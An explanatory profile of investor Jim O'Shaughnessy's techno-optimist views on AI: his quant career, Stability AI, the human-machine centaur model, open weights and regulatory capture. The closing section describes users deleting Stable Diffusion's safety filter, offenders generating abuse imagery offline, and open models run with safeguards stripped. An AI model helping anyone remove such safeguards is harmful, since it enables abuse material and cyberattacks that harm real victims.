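# Jim O'Shaughnessy's techno-optimism about AI risk and regulation

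## Jim O'Shaughnessy's career and his involvement with AI

Jim O'Shaughnessy is an American investor known for picking stocks by fixed rules. He chaired Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, until June 2024. He believes that artificial intelligence (AI) will do far more good than harm, and that people working with machines will outdo machines working alone. He worries most about a few people controlling the technology, so he wants models that anyone can obtain and build on. He also expects a good deal of ordinary damage, such as scams with cloned voices and faked political videos.

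These views make him a techno-optimist, someone who thinks that new technology, left largely free to develop, makes life better on balance. Much of the argument around him concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. People who think advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity are called "doomers", usually dismissively. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the opposite camp, a movement that began online in 2022 and whose members want technological and AI progress to go as fast as possible. When Dave Nadig, a financial futurist at the research firm VettaFi, interviewed O'Shaughnessy in October 2023, he said O'Shaughnessy was clearly no doomer and perhaps a bit of a Pollyanna. O'Shaughnessy, who did not call himself an accelerationist, objected to the second part. He said that the good uses of AI "vastly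 outweigh the bad", but that anyone who denied there would be problems was not a serious person.

### From stock screens to machine learning

O'Shaughnessy grew up in St. Paul, Minnesota, the grandson of a successful oil speculator. He traces his investing method to a family dinner in about 1976, when he was 16 or 17 (he has given both ages). His father and an uncle were arguing over whether IBM was a good company, but they discussed only the man who ran it. He asked whether it would make more sense to look at what the company earned and what a buyer had to pay for those earnings, but neither man was impressed. He told the money manager Barry Ritholtz in *Transcript*, a May 2024 Bloomberg interview, that he then worked through the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index by hand and found that the ten with the lowest prices relative to earnings had done far better than the ten with the highest.

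His first business grew out of a similar suspicion. The general counsel of the computer company Control Data could not tell whether its outside money managers were adding any value, according to *Jim O'Shaugnessy on The Great Arbitrage*, an interview write-up by the venture capital firm Primary. O'Shaughnessy measured how each manager's holdings differed from the average stock and turned those differences into screening rules, which served as a mechanical copy of the manager. Very few managers added anything that the copy did not. He published the technique in a book, *Invest Like the Best*. In *Jim O'Shaughnessy on Infinite Wisdom*, a second Bloomberg interview from March 2025, he told Ritholtz that the copies went on to beat the managers. He said this was because "models don't get stressed", while people make emotional decisions under pressure.

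In *What Works on Wall Street*, the book that made his reputation, he applied the same attitude to about half a century of American stock data. He took two precautions that some earlier academic studies lacked. He kept companies that later went bankrupt or were taken over, because a study of survivors alone makes almost any strategy look good. He also used each accounting figure only from the date investors could have known it, since a company's numbers for the end of March might not have reached the public until May or June.

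O'Shaughnessy spent about five and a half years at the investment bank Bear Stearns, where his group managed about $14 billion, and left in 2007 to run O'Shaughnessy Asset Management as an independent firm. (Advisor Perspectives' *AI, capitalism, & the great reshuffle* gives its founding date as 1988, probably the date of an earlier company of his.) The firm's best-known product was Canvas, software that let a financial adviser build a separate index portfolio for each client, leave out tobacco or gun makers on request, and sell losing stocks to cut the client's tax bill. Canvas revived the idea behind Netfolio, an online investment adviser that O'Shaughnessy started in 1999. That same year he wrote an essay predicting that 85% of existing internet companies would fail. Netfolio came too early, and he now cites it as an example of "cultural lag", the years people take to adopt a technology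 after it becomes available.

Franklin Templeton, one of the largest American asset managers, agreed to buy the firm in September 2021. The firm then managed $6.4 billion, including $1.8 billion in Canvas, as ThinkAdvisor (2021) reported. Franklin Templeton (2022) announced the completed purchase on January 4, 2022. The companies did not disclose the price. As part of the deal, O'Shaughnessy agreed not to start a competing business managing other people's money.

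His interest in AI began during this work, when people in finance still called it machine learning. He called it "the next frontier for quants", the investors who work by statistical rules, because he thought their existing methods had become crowded. Quants buy the same databases and test the same accounting ratios, so their models are much alike. He told Nadig that Cliff Asness, another well-known quant, had trained on exactly the same data as O'Shaughnessy had. In the traditional method, a researcher thinks of a ratio, tests it against past returns and combines it with others that have passed. A machine-learning system can search for patterns that nobody has thought of, so it may find some that competitors have missed.

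But if common data made the old models converge, it may well do the same to the new ones. The project he described to Ritholtz in 2025 avoids this problem by using a different kind of data. His company was looking at software that measures stress in a speaker's voice. The software takes a baseline from an unrelated recording of an executive, then checks for spikes while the same person reassures investors on an earnings call. He had meant to go much further with an AI investment company called Gray Swan, the first business he planned after selling his firm, but he shelved it because the computing would have cost him too much.

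O'Shaughnessy spent his career keeping human judgment out of stock selection, which seems slightly at odds with his belief in the centaur model, in which humans and machines work together. The two are compatible because both involve people, though at different stages. His researchers designed and revised the rules, then let the model choose the stocks. With the newer tools he recommends, a person directs the work at each step. His investing record is good evidence for the first approach but much weaker evidence for the second.

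### The Great Reshuffle and O'Shaughnessy Ventures

O'Shaughnessy calls the present period the Great Reshuffle, when old business and career models stop working because of new technology. He told Ritholtz that the idea came to him around 2017 or 2018, some years before Stable Diffusion or ChatGPT, as he watched playbooks that had worked for decades begin to fail. His starting point was the internet, which let people find colleagues, customers and audiences without moving. By his estimate, the pandemic then sped up the shift to remote work by as much as seven years. When his present company, O'Shaughnessy Ventures, launched publicly a few months after September 2022, its opening statement listed AI as one of three forces, alongside the pandemic and the growth of independent media. In the Primary interview, he gives AI the main role because it lowers the cost of making and distributing almost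 any kind of content.

He expects the reshuffle to hurt some people. He told Nadig that plumbers, massage therapists and others who work with their hands should have a great decade, while the losers will be those doing repetitive knowledge work, such as junior bankers and beginning actuaries. Asked what would become of them, he said they would escape drudgery and, "hopefully", do something more creative. He also told Nadig that the period could turn out open or closed, a distinction that connects the Great Reshuffle to his politics of AI.

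The theory is loose. It covers remote work, publishing, Hollywood and corporate public relations, and he did not name a measurement in either interview that would count against it. It explains why he sees disruption as opportunity. But it is about markets and careers, and a person could accept all of it and still think catastrophic risk is high.

O'Shaughnessy is acting on the theory through O'Shaughnessy Ventures, which calls itself a family office investment and holding company. It invests the family's own money and has no outside partners to answer to. According to the company's *Infinite Adventures*, its venture arm backs very young companies, usually with $1 million or more. The company also runs a fellowship program, which began with twelve $100,000 awards a year, and gives smaller grants of $10,000. It asks for no share in what the recipients produce. Early recipients included a researcher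 in open-source quantum computing and a couple making a documentary about alternative schools.

The publishing and film divisions depend more directly on AI. Infinite Books promises authors more than half of the proceeds, usually 70%. O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz that AI would translate the books, read them aloud in a copy of the author's voice, and write to podcasts in any city where sales had jumped. Infinite Films gives everyone who works on a film a share in it, on the theory that phones and AI tools now let people make good films without studio backing.

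### Stability AI

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund manager, founded Stability AI in London. In August 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. It released the model with open weights, meaning that it published the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone could run and change it. By October more than 200,000 developers had downloaded or licensed it, according to Stability AI (2022), and the company was also planning models for language, audio, video and 3D.

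O'Shaughnessy announced his investment in Stability AI in late September 2022. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), published in Fortune, reports that the funding round closed on September 19, raising $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Stability announced the round on October 17 and said O'Shaughnessy Ventures had led it with the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed. Ritholtz says O'Shaughnessy joined the board as executive chair in September 2022. The title was public by October 18, when the show notes to *Emad Mostaque — The Future of AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) called him the "recently announced Executive Chair". In that episode of his podcast, Infinite Loops, he interviewed the founder of the company he chaired about open and closed AI, safety, and why closed AI is a bad business model.

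One former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that for a long time Stability AI gave its models away and looked for revenue elsewhere, while its computing bills climbed. Coatue gave up its board seat on October 5, 2023, and on October 24 demanded that Mostaque step down. O'Shaughnessy stayed on the board, whose only other members were now Mostaque and two other executives. Mostaque held a majority of the votes, so nobody could remove him. He resigned in March 2024, and the company published a statement in which O'Shaughnessy, as chairman, thanked him and expressed confidence in two interim chief executives.

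The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding* relayed a report that the company had taken in less than $5 million in the first quarter of 2024, lost more than $30 million, and owed nearly $100 million to cloud providers. On June 25, 2024, Stability announced new funding and new leadership. Prem Akkaraju, who had run the visual-effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive, and Sean Parker, the former president of Facebook, became executive chairman. The announcement called O'Shaughnessy, who had been chairman for about 21 months, the company's "Retiring Chairman" (Stability AI, 2024). Stability's financial difficulties are a reason not to assume that giving models away is profitable, but they have no bearing on whether open models are safe.

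### Financial interests

O'Shaughnessy kept a stake in Stability AI after leaving his position as chair. O'Shaughnessy Ventures was among the investors in the company's June 2024 rescue, and he said he was delighted to carry on as an investor. The size of the holding is not public. DL News' *Lightspeed Ventures among crypto VCs piling millions into startup Stability.AI* gave figures for several participants, including about $20 million from the firm Greycroft, but none for him. Stability AI's August 2026 list of backers leaves out O'Shaughnessy Ventures, but such lists are selective, so the omission does not establish that he sold.

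Stability was never his only AI investment. O'Shaughnessy Ventures' *Adventure Time*, a newsletter about the companies it backed in 2023, includes four whose products use AI:

- Wand, a drawing tool that lets artists guide models such as Stable Diffusion with their own sketches
- Obviously AI, which builds predictive models for companies without data scientists
- Valley, which automates sales outreach
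- Synthesis School, which teaches children problem-solving with AI and team games

So he gains if businesses adopt AI quickly, and Wand gains if good image models stay cheap and easy to obtain. But another holding listed in the newsletter, Affinity, sells compliance training to regulated industries and should do better when there are more rules to comply with.

His financial interest in Stability matters most when he makes forecasts about the market. In October 2023, while he was Stability's executive chairman, he told Nadig that large corporations would never trust a closed model like ChatGPT, and then described Stability's custom open models for corporations as a great business. A prediction like that needs outside evidence. His argument against concentrated control, however, can be judged on its reasoning, regardless of his shares. In 2024, well after he invested, he said that he had not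 wanted so powerful a technology in a few hands even before the investment, and that Stability had caught his eye for that reason.

### The record of his views

O'Shaughnessy has given his views on AI mostly in conversation, on his own podcast and as a guest on other people's. The newsletters add short promotional statements. Transcripts of these conversations contain errors, some of which change the meaning. In the Nadig transcript, he calls for AI that everyone can use but appears to say "We want OpenAI", which names Stability's biggest rival. He almost certainly said "open AI". The 2024 Ritholtz transcript has "Sansar model" for "centaur model" and replaces nearly all the speakers' names with "Speaker Changed". Readers must infer from context that Ritholtz raised the subject of AI and drug discovery and that O'Shaughnessy called it a world changer.

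O'Shaughnessy's remarks as a podcast host can be hard to attribute because he sometimes voices his guests' views. In *AI and our System Reshuffle*, a September 2025 episode of Infinite Loops with a machine-generated transcript, he dismisses as a cliché the saying that AI will not take your job but a human using AI will. He was introducing the thesis of his guest, the business writer Sangeet Paul Choudary, whose book *Reshuffle* argues that AI will change how firms coordinate, so the remark is not good evidence that O'Shaughnessy has retreated from his belief in human plus machine. His complaint minutes later about the European Union's "over-legislation of everything" is safe to attribute to him, because he adds that this is just his opinion.

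*Jim O'Shaughnessy*, an interview for the libertarian magazine *Reason* (Gillespie, 2025), covered topics including the Biden administration's AI policy and regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the established firms they were meant to restrain. The published summary doesn't quote O'Shaughnessy's answers. For years he has also used X to post pairs of quotations from other people, which he collected in the book *Two Thoughts*. Those posts, which quote people such as Ludwig von Mises and Frank Zappa, are better evidence of what he likes to read than of what he thinks about AI.

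## AI as a tool that extends human ability

O'Shaughnessy thinks of AI as a set of many tools and doesn't expect one great model to work everything out. In May 2024 he told Ritholtz that he expected many smaller agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), each doing a specific job for one person. He argues that AI is useful for almost everything, takes over dull work, and lets outsiders make things that once required money or connections. He also believes it works best alongside a person.

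### The argument

O'Shaughnessy ranks AI with the wheel, fire and the printing press because he considers it a "multi-use technology" that will affect everything from drug discovery to financial analysis. Economists call this a general-purpose technology. In *The Last Human Chief Of Staff (Ep. 300)*, a 2026 episode of Infinite Loops, he compared AI with electricity and predicted that people would hardly notice it in 10 or 15 years. These comparisons depend on AI doing only what its users want, as a printing press does, which is harder to believe when AI agents act against instructions.

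O'Shaughnessy gives copying and pasting, which he hates, as an example of drudgery. His company's rule is that AI should do every task it can, so that creative people don't spend their days on tedious jobs.

O'Shaughnessy's argument about outsiders is clearest in film. He told Ritholtz that a graduate of a good film school has almost no chance of getting a hearing from the studios. He described Hollywood as close to a guild, because an actor needs film roles to join the union and union membership to get the roles. Some of the trailers people had sent his film company, shot on phones, would have impressed him in a cinema ten years earlier. He thinks the open release of AI models encourages this kind of creativity because more people can tinker with them.

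The last part of O'Shaughnessy's argument is the centaur model, in which humans and machines work together. He predicted a deluge of films and other content made by AI alone, said that "most of it's gonna suck", and expected the combination of human and machine to win. He still held this view in 2026, when he described his company's mantra as "human-in-the-loop, a centaur model" in *AI Tools That Give Creators More Control (Ep. 314)*. He expects so much bad material that people will pay well for someone with good taste to sort through it, and his company plans to sell that service.

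A person could accept the rest of this argument and still reject the centaur model. AI might remove drudgery and let more people make films, yet do its best work without a human partner.

### How the partnership works

O'Shaughnessy's most detailed example, from the 2024 interview, is Wand, the drawing tool his company invested in. An artist feeds their own work into the model and asks for variations. The artist picks one that suggests something new, reworks it, sends it back and repeats the process. One artist told O'Shaughnessy that he would never have thought of doing the picture that way, but loved it.

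The model quickly produces options, while the artist supplies the starting material, chooses which options to pursue and decides when to stop. Together they could plausibly do better than either alone, since few people would draw dozens of versions of their own picture and the model can't predict which one the artist will like. But O'Shaughnessy, an investor in the product, offered only one satisfied customer's testimony as evidence. He didn't compare the results with pictures that the model made by itself.

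O'Shaughnessy also uses AI in his own writing. In 2026 he was working on a thriller, and he estimated that AI had let him do ten years of research in nine months, though he said he had never formally calculated it. He writes his drafts by hand, types them up, asks a model how bad they are and then challenges it to do better.

He also wants the creator to stay in control. His company is building Infinite Canvas, software meant to let a novelist change a character and then update the whole manuscript to match. It might also let readers write a different ending, but only if the author allows it. Mykhailo Marynenko, who is building it, said in the same conversation that he had trained a simulation of himself to write his emails and that he never needs to change anything, which leaves him with little part in writing them.

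O'Shaughnessy's proposal for science gives AI a larger share of the work. He told Ritholtz that researchers win funding by promising to show something new, so few of them look for things that don't work. He wanted to have a language model generate many hypotheses that would fail, and to publish them in a database open to all scientists. When he spoke with Choudary in September 2025, this was still a plan that depended on his company's AI lab being fully running.

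The problem is real, because a laboratory can waste years repeating a failure that nobody published. But when a model predicts that a hypothesis will fail, somebody still has to run the experiment, and he did not mention that step in either conversation. Without it, the database would be a list of guesses, and a scientist who trusted it might pass over an idea that works.

O'Shaughnessy told Ritholtz that AI could discover drugs for untreatable diseases and find new uses for existing drugs, so that one that failed against malaria might treat something else. Both are sensible uses for a system that can search far more combinations than a chemist can. He also said that much of the testing could be done on a computer model of a human being instead of on people or animals. That may be true of early screening, but a drug can fail because of biology that the model's builders don't yet understand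 and so can't include. Promising candidates still have to go through human trials, which take years.

### Jobs and basic income

In 2024 O'Shaughnessy expected AI to create jobs that nobody could yet imagine, as it had already created the job of prompt engineer, someone who specializes in writing instructions for models. By September 2025 he was more worried. He told Choudary that junior jobs were disappearing, and with them the chance to learn from experienced colleagues. Investment banks used to make trainees redo the same document over and over, and AI now does this work. The repetition was also how trainees learned the job, which complicates his argument about drudgery.

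Choudary's more basic objection was that augmentation, in which a machine helps a worker, can also cost workers money. People often see it as the safe alternative to automation, in which the machine takes over the job. Experienced taxi drivers once had an advantage because they knew the roads. Google Maps gave newcomers much the same ability, so drivers became interchangeable and lost their power over prices. O'Shaughnessy agreed, and recalled a London cabbie who had spent years memorizing the streets and angrily told him that people like O'Shaughnessy were wiping out that advantage.

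A tool can extend almost everybody's abilities and still leave the people who already had those abilities worse off. O'Shaughnessy said he feared the rise of a "cognitive elite" of people who are good at asking questions and judging answers. He said the gap between them and everyone else could destabilize society.

This worry is why he is interested in universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. He used to oppose it. In an undated interview with the investor Eric Jorgenson, *Learning to Learn, AI Disruption, and the Future of Publishing*, he said that he regularly asked an AI model for the best case against his own opinions, and that he had changed his mind about this one. He supports experiments with basic income rather than any particular scheme. He expects most of them to fail, and said he would put his own money into trying several versions.

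O'Shaughnessy told Choudary that the evidence against basic income was "fairly overwhelming", and that as a quant he found it painful to keep considering the idea anyway. He did so because he thought the coming changes were so large that society should not rule anything out. His position is hard to assess as policy because in neither conversation did he name any studies or say how large the payments should be or who should fund them. Choudary preferred to slow automation down, for instance by letting machines take over a task only when they are 90% accurate rather than 70%, but O'Shaughnessy did not take up that suggestion.

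He still expects a good outcome. He told Jorgenson that jobs will become more interesting, but that the adjustment will take longer than many people think and some will never manage it "through no fault of their own". In the 2026 chief-of-staff episode, he gave the example of a 55-year-old who has done the same work for 30 years, but he was not worried about talented people.

### The last human chief of staff

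The guest in that episode was Jean-Marc Daecius, O'Shaughnessy's chief of staff. The title comes from his promise to be "your last human chief of staff", which O'Shaughnessy said had won Daecius the job. When O'Shaughnessy asked him to explain it, Daecius described a much milder goal, software that would read his email, pick out what mattered and rearrange his to-do list around the day's meetings, so that he had time for longer projects. He also recalled that when O'Shaughnessy asked him to write a proposal for a new tool, he spent the weekend building a working version instead. The company now uses it almost every day.

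All of this fits the augmentation thesis except the promise itself, because if Daecius has no human successor, software will have replaced the chief of staff rather than helped one. O'Shaughnessy's partial answer is that AI lets his businesses run without a hundred employees while the people they do employ spend their time on more valuable work. The company could remain a team of humans and machines even as particular jobs vanish. AI would then augment the people who stay, but it wouldn't help those the company never hires. Infinite Books can pay generous royalties partly because, as O'Shaughnessy told Jorgenson, AI spares the publisher from hiring people to do repetitive work.

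O'Shaughnessy's rule is that AI should do anything it can. The rule also sets no minimum for the human share of the work, so that share shrinks as the models improve. He asked Daecius what it would take for one person to run a billion-dollar company. Such a company would still be a centaur, though the human part would be very small. He joked to the producers in the room that they were "probably solid for a while".

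### Testing the centaur claim

The idea of the centaur became well known through freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, argued that a human paired with a machine could beat the strongest program playing alone. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) quotes a 2010 passage in which he wrote that a weak player who used the machine well did better than a strong player who used it less well. That supports O'Shaughnessy's condition that people build the loop "the right way". But the partnership worked while the human still knew something that the machine did not, and chess programs have since become so much stronger that even a grandmaster would struggle to improve on their moves.

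*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two comparisons that determine whether this is still true in other fields. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Augmentation is enough to support most of what O'Shaughnessy says about tools, but his claim that human plus machine will win requires synergy.

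In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores and corrects for small samples. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

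The result depended on which partner was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI pairs gained 0.46 over the better partner when the human was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case in which working with an AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but the AI alone reached 73%. Creative tasks looked more promising than decisions, according to MIT Sloan (2024), which gives O'Shaughnessy some support because most of his examples are creative.

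Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and shows much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but did 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone.

The second figure is less secure, because only 171 of the results included a test of AI alone. The experiments also varied widely, and AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, with the researchers checking samples of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the figure counts against a general claim that human plus machine wins. More encouragingly, pairs did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Wand divides work this way, with the model producing variations and the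 artist choosing among them. But Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding about divided work exploratory, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

Medicine has some clear cases of synergy between people and AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. The humans and the models made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out. In research with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients, Saghafian's laboratory found that an algorithm that incorporated experts' intuition outperformed both the plain algorithm and the experts.

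One arrangement pools the judgments of several people and models, and the other builds human judgment into the model. Neither is quite what O'Shaughnessy has in mind. He treats "centaur" and "human-in-the-loop" as synonyms, while Saghafian and Idan distinguish centaurs from ordinary human-in-the-loop systems.

A model's wrong answers can also mislead the person checking them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience only partly protected them.

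However, radiologists working with a good AI system can do very well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports on a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference may be due to chance. The trial provides strong evidence for augmentation from real patients, but it doesn't settle whether there is synergy, because it did not test AI alone.

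The Remote Labor Index does test AI alone. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* to measure how much remote work AI can automate. It gives agents whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and data analysis (Import AI, 2026). The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

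The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that the top score was about 16% by July 2026, nearly double the next model's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

O'Shaughnessy predicts that most purely machine-made work will be poor. By the index's standard he is still right, since the best agent falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. Thirteen months earlier, however, the best agent at the time fell short on 39 in 40. If progress continues at anything like this rate, the prediction will soon be wrong for this kind of work, which includes the design and video that his own companies deal in. He could reply that he meant what people churn out when it costs them nothing, not what the best model can do with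 a proper brief. His prediction about slop would then hold, but he would still need to show that adding a human improves the best machine work. The index doesn't test this, because it doesn't pair agents with freelancers. A good designer using the same agent might well beat both the agent and the freelancer working alone, but in the experiments so far, people working with a stronger AI have often made its results worse.

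## Open models, concentrated power and regulation

The centaur model only helps people who have access to good AI. O'Shaughnessy worries that a few companies will decide who gets access and on what terms. He told Ritholtz in May 2024 that AI was so powerful that he "did not want it controlled by a panopticon controlled by a few". The panopticon is the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen guard can watch every inmate.

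The word suits AI because a handful of firms could control what the technology does for everyone else and watch their users, who type private questions and unfinished work into it. O'Shaughnessy wants open weights to limit the firms' control, and AI that people can run privately to limit surveillance.

### The case for open weights

A customer of a closed model sends requests to the company's computers and gets answers back. The company can raise the price, change the model or refuse to serve somebody. Anyone who has a model's weights can run a copy on their own machine, and the developer can't switch it off. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training with their own examples. This costs far less than training a model from nothing, because the expensive part of the training is already done.

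The image generator Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, could run on a good home graphics card, so hobbyists could use it on their own computers. Its best-known rival, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, ran only on OpenAI's servers. Users soon taught Stable Diffusion to draw a particular face or imitate a style from a handful of pictures, and programmers built it into drawing software. O'Shaughnessy compared the burst of creativity to the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared. He also said that nobody had released a model with all its weights before. OpenAI had published the weights of its text model GPT-2 in 2019, but the public had never had the weights of an image generator this good.

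He also thinks openness makes the models better. He likes the saying that even a brilliant person can't list the things that would never occur to them. If many people can tinker with a model, some will try what its makers missed. His example is Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the web. He says it succeeded because different people worked on different problems.

The comparison with Linux is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read the Linux source code, find a faulty line and send in a correction, and everyone who installs the next version benefits. Nobody can read a model's weights like that. A hobbyist can improve a copy, but thousands of improved copies don't easily combine into one better model. In *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, Liu interviews the licensing lawyer Heather Meeker, who distinguishes open weights from a truly open model. A developer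 can publish the weights and still keep the training data and code secret.

Cost matters even more. Linux began as a student's project on a home computer, whereas training a leading model takes a lot of money. The public gets open models only as long as rich organizations choose to give them away, and Stability AI's cash shortage shows why one might stop. Open weights therefore let many more people use existing models, but don't give them the means to make the next one. They still weaken the owners of closed models, whose customers can go elsewhere.

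### Private AI

O'Shaughnessy uses closed models himself. In 2024 he was using OpenAI's models and the search tool Perplexity and looking at Anthropic's Claude, and by 2026 he said he used all the commercial language models. He wants people to have an alternative to closed models, which is a more modest aim than replacing them.

O'Shaughnessy is "a huge believer in private AIs" because he thinks an assistant's value depends on the data it can access. Ritholtz, for example, could ask an assistant with access to his calendar where he and O'Shaughnessy last had lunch. People will share that much data only if they are sure nobody else can see it. O'Shaughnessy's company now runs AI on its premises, using models it has fine-tuned for its work.

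The Chinese model DeepSeek shows why open weights don't guarantee this kind of privacy. In *AI Tools That Give Creators More Control*, O'Shaughnessy asked his engineer, Mykhailo Marynenko, whether users had known that almost all their queries were going to the Chinese Communist Party. Marynenko qualified the premise, saying that DeepSeek had published its weights, so people could run the model themselves or use an American host. Most people instead downloaded the Chinese app, which processed their data in China.

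O'Shaughnessy conceded that very few people have an expert like Marynenko to help them. For everyone else, privacy depends on what the company running the model does with their data, and open weights don't affect that. The company plans to address this with a data system that would leave information on a person's phone, lend it out for a fixed time and show where it went. A law could also limit what companies do with data, and O'Shaughnessy came close to asking for one in the same conversation.

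### The rules he accepts and the rules he rejects

Marynenko had bought an AI microphone on Amazon and examined its software. He found that the device was built to recognize two phrases that are politically sensitive in China, but he hadn't worked out what it did when it recognized them. The Chinese version of the privacy policy listed more companies handling the data than the American one. He wanted the law to require documentation of such features. O'Shaughnessy said he was "not a huge fan of regulation", but that this rule "might make sense for American consumers", and asked why it didn't exist.

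He also supports some much larger laws. In *How to Bring Common Sense Back to America*, a 2026 conversation with the lawyer Philip Howard, he said he was completely in favor of the Civil Rights Act and the Clean Water Act. He objects to what came later, which he called a "giant squid of regulatory morass". He also blames overuse of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a new activity until someone shows it is safe. Following the physicist David Deutsch, he thinks societies that take this too far stop innovating and die.

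O'Shaughnessy told Howard that "the human running the AI needs to be accountable", which could mean the developer or the user. The difference matters a lot for open models, because a developer held responsible for everything strangers did with its weights would probably stop publishing them. Holding users responsible would discourage publication much less.

O'Shaughnessy rejects bans. In *How AI is Reinventing Investigative Journalism*, he told Brian Chau, who once worked in Washington for pro-AI policies, that every technology can serve good and bad ends. He said people responded to the danger of fire with fire departments, alarms, extinguishers and exits instead of trying to prohibit it. The analogy supports more regulation than he may intend, because the law requires many buildings to have alarms and exits, and inspectors can keep a building closed until the owner installs them.

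### Regulatory capture

His main argument against AI rules is that the largest companies will shape them. He has discussed this since at least October 2023, when Infinite Loops (2023) listed regulatory capture among the topics of his conversation with James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In February 2024, the show notes to *Rohit Krishnan — Demystifying AI* listed "Regulating AI" and "Open Source, Closed Source & Big Brother". These headings show that he was discussing the subject by then, but they don't include his opinions.

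In the *Reason* interview of February 2025, O'Shaughnessy and Gillespie discussed Joe Biden's AI policy and then what might go right under Donald Trump, "especially if special interests are kept at bay". The topic headings include the idea that Trump "could possibly be better for innovation" and the question of how to curb rent-seeking by billionaires, meaning the use of political influence to gain wealth without producing anything. The wording is the magazine's, but it suggests hope about Trump mixed with worry about the rich men around him.

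Biden's main AI measure was an executive order of October 2023 that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump had just repealed it when Chau spoke to the podcaster Jim Rutt in *Transcript of EP 283*, and the repeal was one of two major actions on AI that Chau described. The order told the Commerce Department to study open models but did not restrict them. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency advised monitoring the risks without limiting publication for the time being. That advice is evidence against the criticism that Biden's policy was an attack on openness.

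Regulatory capture can happen without a conspiracy because officials need technical knowledge and the leading companies have most of it. Those companies naturally recommend tests they already run. Compliance also has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over billions in revenue but a small firm can't. O'Shaughnessy explained the general logic to Howard using teachers' unions. He said that if he ran one, he would call for more laws in its favor, because that is what the job rewards. He thinks studying the incentives is more useful than finding scapegoats.

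Others make the same charge about AI. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes years of intense lobbying for laws that would lead to regulatory capture or suppress open source. The policy writer Dean Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin he feared that early rules would target runaway AI when the real problem is concentrated power, would be run by bodies that the industry had captured, and would make open alternatives harder to build. Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 because the new reasoning models had impressed him.

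Companies can also capture policy by keeping it weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. They warn that capture could harm safety, fairness and transparency as well as innovation. By this definition, a company that writes a safety test only it can pass has captured policy, and so has one that persuades Congress to drop the test. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to watch who writes the rules, but it doesn't by itself show that fewer rules would be better.

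The reforms O'Shaughnessy admires could also give large companies an advantage. Howard wants short laws that state principles and let officials use their judgment. He told O'Shaughnessy that Australia had replaced a thick rule book for nursing homes with 31 principles, and that within a year the homes were twice as good. Principles like these would spare a small AI company a thousand-item checklist. But they also give officials more discretion, and large firms with permanent offices in the capital are best placed to influence how officials use it.

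### Misuse of published models

A company that finds people abusing its closed model can block their accounts or change the model for everyone. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can do neither for the copies on other people's computers. Users can also remove the safeguards. Stable Diffusion's original code filtered sexual images in a separate step that users could delete. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for a later version, but people kept using the old one.

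The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, published *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* in October 2023, while O'Shaughnessy was Stability's chairman. Users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-made images in a single month. The charity's analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. Offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make the images offline, undetected.

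Open language models carry a similar risk. Someone planning a cyberattack could run one with its safeguards removed, and no company could see the requests or cut off access.

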